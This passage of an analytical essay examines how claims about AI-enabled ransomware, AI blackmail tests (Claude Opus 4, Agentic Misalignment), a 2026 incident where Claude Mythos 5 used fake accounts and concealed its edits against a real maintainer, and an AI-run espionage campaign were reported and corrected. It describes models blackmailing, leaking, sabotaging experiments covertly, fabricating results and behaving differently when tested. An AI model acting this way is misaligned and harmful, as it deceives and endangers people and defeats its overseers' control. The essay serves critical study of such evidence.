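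The "just" in Slashdot's headline is misleading in another way. PromptLock's harmless origin makes it useless as evidence of what criminals were doing in 2025, but doesn't affect the experiment's findings about what a language model can do. Raz warned that real attackers were probably working on something similar. He had no more evidence of that than anyone else, but it was a reasonable conjecture.

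### How far the corrections travelled

ESET published its correction about a week after its announcement. It could do so quickly because the question had a definite answer and the people who knew it contacted ESET. The announcement had also included indicators of compromise for seven samples.

The 80% claim lasted much longer. MIT removed the paper nearly seven months after the date on it and seven weeks after the September articles. No one could check the claim quickly, because Siegel and colleagues had published neither their data nor a definition of AI use. Critics who had no part in the work eventually corrected the claim, arguing from the footnotes and their own experience. MIT then removed it without explicitly retracting it. The US Air Force's denial of the drone story had at least given editors a sentence to quote, while MIT's phrase "being updated" gives them almost nothing.

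Perhaps for this reason, news of the withdrawal often didn't reach the places that had spread the number. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out that the same TechRadar reporter, Efosa Udinmwen, wrote both the credulous story and the mocking one. The later article says "several outlets" had cited the paper but doesn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and the earlier article had no link to the later one. The later article also cites Google's AI search summary as evidence against the figure, an odd source for a story about unsupported claims. Sivesind's article still had no correction in July 2026. A month later, Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* was still presenting the 80% as "a shocking statistic" from recent research.

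The PromptLock correction probably spread further than the correction to the percentage. Tom's Hardware and Slashdot put it in their headlines, NYU had good reason to publicise it, and ESET's page now opens with it. It also made a good story, with a twist and a sympathetic student. A percentage that turns out to have no basis is a duller story, and a company that has used the percentage in a sales presentation has little reason to look for a correction.

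### What criminals were doing with AI

By 2026 there was some better evidence about AI in malicious programs, though evidence about ransomware was still limited. The most useful source is *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malicious or suspicious files with some connection to AI, searched the company's records for them, and found that 12 had turned up on customers' computers.

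The other 97% were mostly similar to PromptLock. Some were demonstrations by researchers, recognisable by details such as a payment address from which nobody could collect the ransom. Others came from security teams testing their own defences. Some contained no real AI and used the name of a well-known chatbot to get people to click. A count of AI ransomware based on searches of public collections would therefore include a great deal of research.

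Seven of the twelve files that did reach customers were versions of FunkSec, the smallest of the eight groups in the MIT paper and the only ransomware among the twelve. Several research teams believe that its makers wrote part of the code with a language model. The seven versions appeared within six days, which Unit 42 thinks points to AI assistance, although a human programmer making small changes could work that fast too. If the assessment is right, criminals had at least one working example of generative AI ransomware by January 2025, and Beaumont went too far when he wrote that it "is not a thing". Even so, the finished program behaved like any other ransomware, and Palo Alto Networks' ordinary defences recognised it.

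Unit 42's figure of 12 out of 405, or 3%, is the share of AI-linked files that reached a customer, but it could easily be misreported as the share of ransomware that uses AI. The count also covers only the customers of one company, which is keen to report that its products blocked everything. Unit 42 looked for AI in or around the malicious file. A gang that uses a chatbot to write its phishing emails, translate its threats or read through stolen accounts leaves no trace of this in the program that locks the files, and this may well be the most common way gangs use AI.

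The report is also older than its title suggests, because Unit 42's records end in June 2025, before PromptLock and the general rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026. It is unclear how much of that rise involved ransomware. Siegel's fallback position, that gangs are using AI more and that someone should measure it, could easily be correct.

He now has funding to try. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026) announced a €700,000 grant, awarded in January 2026 to the centre, the University of Twente and the Disem Institute, for a project called CyGENT. One of its aims is to "distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones", a distinction the 80% paper needed but lacked. The project will draw on large collections of malicious files, including VirusTotal, where ESET found PromptLock. Such collections can help researchers learn to recognise AI-written code. To find out how many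 attacks involve AI, researchers would also need records of real break-ins and a way to tell what the criminals did beforehand.

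## The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 (2025)

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and by the next day news sites were reporting that the model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair. The test had taken place, unlike the colonel's drone simulation, and the model did write the threats. Anthropic's researchers had invented the engineer, the affair and the company.

### The test

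The researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take Claude offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, the researchers told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

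In the system card, Anthropic reported that Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs of the scenario even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also blackmailed the engineer, but less often.

These rates depend on the model having few choices. When it had more options, Claude strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The researchers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

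Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84%, because researchers had to search for a situation that produced blackmail, and once they had found one, the model blackmailed the engineer most of the time. Neither the 84% nor the word "rare" is an estimate of how likely Claude is to blackmail an ordinary user. Anthropic thought the behaviour did not reflect a tendency in ordinary use, and noted that the model nearly always acted openly. It concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

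### The headlines

Fortune covered the test in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025). The headline gives the model's supposed motive, avoiding shutdown, but omits that this was a test and that the engineer did not exist. Further down, the article calls the test "fictional and highly contrived" and mentions that the model had no ethical options.

Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* has the same omission in its headline and misidentifies the target. In the scenario, Claude threatened an engineer at the fictional company, not Claude's creators. This article also explains further down that the scenario was fictional.

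PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without the test conditions. Readers who don't know what a "rollout" is could easily think the figure describes the model's general behaviour. The headline also quotes a finding that Claude "engages in strategic deception" more than any other leading model studied. That finding came from Apollo Research, an outside testing group, and was about an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic attributed the result largely to that version's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, which it believed it had mostly fixed before release.

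IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* did better because it included the word "test", but it didn't rule out that the test involved real people.

Unlike the MIT working paper on ransomware, Anthropic's system card did not itself exaggerate, at least on this point. One paragraph after giving the 84% figure, it explains that Claude had no other options.

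### Sixteen models

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described a larger set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model called Alex monitors email at a fictional firm, Summit Bridge. The emails show that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, will have the model wiped at five o'clock that afternoon and is having an affair.

The researchers explained that they had closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

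They then varied the model's possible reasons for acting. In some versions, the system prompt gave it a goal, usually to serve American interests, and the company was adopting a different one. In others, the model had no assigned goal but faced replacement. In a second scenario, a model that did not face replacement could leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm that shared its goal. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which each model blackmailed Kyle or leaked the blueprints.

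| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
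| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both the conflicting goal and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, so access to a secret was not enough to produce blackmail. Llama 4 Maverick did leak the blueprints, but in only one run.

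The popular explanation that the AI was trying to save itself fits some models better than others. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle when the only threat was replacement, but it leaked the blueprints in 99 of 100 runs when it did not face replacement and only its goal was threatened. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86 runs when it had no assigned goal. Even in that case, Anthropic could not determine how much of the behavior came from a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup.

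With a system prompt instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In another version of the test, the executive is trapped in a server room and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived".

Anthropic cautions in the study that real workplaces offer more choices than failure or harm. The prompts also placed all the important facts close together, which may have created what Anthropic calls a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must go off. A model trained on much fiction may treat the affair as something it is supposed to use. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common.

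In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. Anthropic suggested that artificial tests might therefore underestimate the problem. That is possible, but the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever made it treat some runs as real may also have made blackmail more likely. Asking the question also seems to have had a large effect, since the figures imply that Claude blackmailed Kyle in between 16% and 30% of all 500 runs, far below the rates in the table.

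### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025) criticised research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. It compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The twelve researchers who wrote it all worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the same risks.

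Those attempts began with great excitement. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, until he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. When Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

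Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They argued that researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and used language that implied that models have beliefs and desires. They singled out the blackmail scenario because it ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, put strong pressure on the model and steered it towards the unethical act in other ways. They thought it showed that models can behave this way but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in the real world.

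Parts of this criticism don't fit *Agentic Misalignment* well. The study had control conditions and ran each scenario 100 times per model. Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that the researchers "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenarios are contrived, but the main text has a section on this.

They also suggested that some supposed scheming is only a model following instructions, or wavering between contradictory ones. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but then learns that another is better. Nobody would consider it dangerous for switching. This comparison fits experiments in which a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, but it fits less well when a model used Kyle's affair as leverage in 37% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

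Their objection to the language is harder to answer. *Agentic Misalignment* describes models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to injure anyone after the show. Nobody can tell from the transcripts alone whether Claude was pursuing a goal of its own or continuing a thriller that Anthropic had started. A company that uses such a model to read its emails might not care much about the difference, but it matters for predicting what the model will do in other situations.

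Anthropic replies that it found the behaviour only because it looked for it. If harmful actions are rare, researchers who watch ordinary use may see nothing until someone has been hurt. Car makers run crash tests for a similar reason, and the results aren't taken as evidence that cars tend to drive into walls. But a crash test is useful only if it resembles crashes that happen on roads, and the same limit applies to the blackmail test.

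Summerfield and colleagues say they take the risk seriously and accept that provoked examples can reveal worst cases. They ask researchers to establish whether the behaviour recurs, how often and under what conditions. *Agentic Misalignment* had answered much of this for one family of invented situations, but nobody had yet done so for real ones.

### Newer models and newer tests

The follow-up study *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. But a famous test gradually becomes less informative, because models learn from text on the internet, which now includes many discussions of Kyle and his affair. Anthropic had seen a similar effect in 2025, when an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier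 study, probably because the study's published transcripts were in its training data.

Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for other failures. In one invented scenario, an AI company planned an experiment that the model had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many did so openly without permission. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors.

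The researchers warn against ranking models by these results. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the details to particular models, so a low score may only mean that they had not found the right scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 deceived real people during a test that AISI was running. Earlier that year, Anthropic had held back the first version in that model family from general release.

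According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the test required AI agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

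In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it in several cases. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

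AISI accepted part of the blame. Faulty instructions in some runs had made the challenge look impossible to solve without breaking its limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deception. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American about this and similar incidents at AI companies.

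On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, while a simulator generated the outside world's responses. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer.

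After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but even after all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "do not attack", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

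During the real incident, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". In the replays, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too.

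Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Other researchers at AISI had warned against such mental language a year earlier, but here it has a fairly clear meaning. Järviniemi's team found clearly bad arguments only for the maintainer being simulated, a conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and none for the maintainer being real.

Results for later models are mixed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model attacked more often than its predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it might be being tested.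 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement in newer models.

Some of the coverage again confused a test with an event. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) has a headline about an AI continuing its attack even after tests "flagged the risk to real people". The attack on real people happened in July, but the runs in which Mythos 5 continued despite added warnings were simulations, in which nobody could be harmed. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) implies that the attack caused harm, though AISI had found none.

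### Whether it happens only in fiction

Since July 2026, it has been clear that AI models also deceive and pressure people outside invented stories. The maintainer was real, and the researchers had not written a plot that led to the fake accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent whose code had been rejected by matplotlib, a volunteer project. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind, which is closer to blackmail than anything Mythos 5 did.

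The incident supports a narrower claim than the headlines of 2025 suggested. Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task, and AISI reported no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. In the blackmail test, Anthropic deliberately left Claude Opus 4 with no acceptable way to reach its goal. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions appeared to leave Mythos 5 in the same position. Such a situation can therefore arise by accident, which weakens the objection that the blackmail test was too artificial to matter.

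The incident also complicates Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor, because an actor knows when the play is over, whereas Mythos 5 treated real people as part of the exercise. In the replays, the model kept attacking in situations where it could correctly state that the maintainer was real, which counts against excusing it as confused rather than malicious. However, the replays were also simulations, and the model may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often.

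*Lessons from a Chimp* asked for proper frequencies, and that request still applies. The rate of nine runs out of 43 comes from one model on unusually hard tasks, with its filters off and with internet access. AISI wrote in August that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

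## Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign (2025)

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation. The targets were real, unlike the engineer in the blackmail test. But Anthropic held nearly all the evidence and published little of it.

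### What Anthropic reported

The longest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. It attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". In the ten days after it noticed the activity, it banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

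People chose the targets, built the software that passed tasks to Claude, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Claude then worked for hours at a time. A person had to step in at a few points, such as to approve the move from examining a network to attacking it or to decide which data to take. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention".

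Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some sceptics overlooked this qualification. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* said the company had reported "fully AI-orchestrated cyberattacks", which is more than it had claimed.

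### What "80 to 90%" measures

Most coverage, including an article in Fortune (2025) the next day, repeated Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic described that work in several ways in its publications and in congressional testimony in December by Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team.

| Where the figure appears | What AI did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report | "Tactical" operations or work |
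| Shorter summary on Anthropic's website | The campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required people |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out the difference between the first two but said it was unclear whether it mattered. It probably does, because "tactical" work seems to exclude choosing the targets and building the software, while "the campaign" ought to include both. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the trade publication CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part and took a great deal of human work (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

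Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests that reached Claude. These records are good evidence that a program sent the requests, because nobody can type several a second for long. They are much weaker evidence of how much work people did, because Anthropic could see only what happened inside its own product. If a hacker spent an afternoon testing stolen passwords by hand, Claude's records would not show it. Anthropic also thought the group had passed its access to other teams after the break-ins, and the records would not show those teams' work either.

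The percentage also depends on the unit. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. By time, Claude does 86% to 99% of the work in these examples. Counting actions would give another result, and neither measure reflects how much each contribution mattered. If Claude takes a hundred actions and a person makes five decisions, Claude accounts for 95% of the total, even though any one of the person's decisions could have ended the attack.

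The figure also counts failed attempts, so it is not a success rate. Each time Claude invented a password, tried it and failed, it added to its share of the activity without helping the hackers. Graham offered a more useful measure in his written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. That would have saved the hackers a lot of work, but he did not explain how Anthropic had calculated the estimate.

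The number of human decisions is similarly unclear. In its web summary, Anthropic put it at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The company's full report sometimes uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target. If the summary uses the word that way, attacks on 30 targets could have involved as many as 180 decisions. Some of these took judgement and enough knowledge of hacking to notice when something looked wrong. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, citing the Wall Street Journal, includes "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" among the operators' interventions.

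Anthropic corrected the request rate in its web summary but has not changed the 80 to 90% figure. The summary originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. A day later, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower and in line with the full report. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, still repeated the old figure after the December hearing. Lee also wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that the hackers had made only four to six decisions during the operation and that all the targets were in the United States. Graham's testimony, however, mentions foreign governments and global companies among the targets.

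### The missing evidence

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them.

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticized the 80% ransomware paper, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" in terms of useful intelligence. The Stack collected similar reactions from two pseudonymous specialists. One, djnn, listed the kinds of evidence that such reports normally contain and found none of them in Anthropic's. The other, Kostas T, summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack contrasted it with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which included indicators and covered another group with suspected links to China that used language models.

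Other critics wanted different evidence. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in or where the model had failed. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see logs.

Indicators would have helped to confirm that the campaign took place, but they would have revealed little about AI's share of it, because a break-in with a stolen password may look much the same whether a person or a program typed it. Checking the 80 to 90% figure would require Claude's logs and preferably some record of what the hackers did elsewhere. Volexity, by contrast, could study the attacks themselves but had to infer the use of AI from clues such as nonsensical decisions, and it warned that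 no single clue could prove it.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other AI developers. In an August report on misuse, Anthropic (2025) had already described sharing indicators with outside safety teams.

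Klein's answer describes a choice but gives no reason for it, though there could be good ones. Full logs might teach other hackers how to copy the attack, and a public list of indicators might show this group what investigators knew about it. The first reason would not apply to a simple list of network addresses, however. Private sharing may protect the firms that receive the information, but it doesn't help a small company outside the arrangement or a reader trying to decide whether to believe the story.

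Anthropic gave a little more detail about why it blamed China. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the hackers used to hide their location, the choice of targets, and working hours that matched Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking. Working hours are weak evidence because many people share a time zone and hackers can imitate a timetable, so the attribution depends largely on technical evidence that Anthropic has not published.

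Two observers found the hackers' choice of Claude strange. The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers needed an American product if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought such a group would normally build something private, and guessed that this one wanted the US government to notice. Graham thought the hackers had probably picked Claude because it was good at writing code and working independently.

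Some organisations took the report seriously without settling these questions. Within two weeks, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced that senior members wanted to question the company. Its title describes the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is more cautious wording than Anthropic's. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, later added this one and attributed it to a group with a "likely China nexus". The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. ExtraHop's *Anthropic AI Attack* (2025), a post by a network security company, called the campaign "the first verified instance" of its kind, a stronger claim than the "first reported" in Anthropic's own title.

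### Ordinary tools and other people's results

Beaumont also objected that the hackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that security products already detect. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence thought the report mostly repackaged trends known for years. Daniel Card, another security professional, complained that many organisations still use bad passwords and don't fix known flaws, so intruders can break in with simple scripts and hardly need AI.

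Anthropic had conceded most of the facts behind this objection. It wrote that the hackers relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", programs that security staff use to look for weaknesses in their own networks. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. The dispute was over whether old techniques become more dangerous when a machine can combine them with little help.

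In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but found it frightening that AI had largely directed them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient, but still expected automation to change the threat faster than defences could adapt. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected exaggeration, but saw cause for concern even if Anthropic had overstated the AI's autonomy.

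Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, said that if an AI agent runs familiar tools, defenders face "nothing new to defend against" but have much less time to notice and respond. His point is consistent with Beaumont's description of the tools, but it does not imply that the attack was unimportant.

Tentler's main objection, based on his own experience, was to ask why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" while everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Many programmers would recognise the complaint, but Tentler misread the number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did up to 90% of the work, not that it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Anthropic also reported that most of the intrusions failed and that Claude often made things up.

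The hackers could also tolerate more failure than most users. A programmer who asks for ten functions usually needs all ten to work, whereas a spy who attacks 30 organisations may be satisfied with getting into three. The hackers had also built software around Claude that ordinary users don't have. These differences explain how an unreliable model could be useful to them, but they don't show that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

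### Who gained from the story

Some critics thought the report served Anthropic's interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. He told Senator Chris Murphy, whom the report had alarmed, that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating the senator. Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Rudis said that hype is good for business.

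The report does contain some advertising. Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. But the company admitted that spies had used its product against governments and that its safeguards had failed to stop them at first. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released models of the kind he was defending.

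The Stack raised a more specific reason for doubt. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed in a post that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". When the researcher Sean Heelan examined the post's example, the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the repair. Clinton responded that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The example gave specialists some reason not to take the company's word about hacking, though it doesn't discredit a later investigation by another team.

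### The attacks of 2026

A year later, people outside Anthropic had much more evidence of attacks run largely by AI. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was finding large numbers of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them.

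Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be right, because hackers can use AI to find old weaknesses as well as newly discovered ones. Attackers were using programs in which AI agents do much of the hacking, and many of these programs were originally meant for authorised security tests. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and good security practice could prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The agents were also fairly easy to detect, at least for now.

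The FBI gave a similar account of a program called ARTEX. In a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI wrote that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that it let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. One set of attacks, on South Korean financial institutions, exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

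On 5 December the bureau followed this with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explained that a Trump administration executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. Without that context, the bureau's title sounds as if machines cleverer than any human were attacking the government. The FBI did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

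This time the FBI published evidence that defenders could check for themselves. It released network addresses and other traces of ARTEX, including 102 addresses by the count in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). It advised organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because a harmless user might have it by now. Such indicators go out of date, but the FBI still thought them worth publishing. Their release weakens any argument that AI-run attacks are too sensitive for indicators to be published, although an investigation of foreign spies may need more secrecy.

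These events answer some of the objections from 2025. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that AI agents can carry out long sequences of hacking tasks for people outside the laboratories. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute. But models had improved greatly since September 2025, so what they could do in late 2026 doesn't establish how much Claude did in the 2025 campaign.

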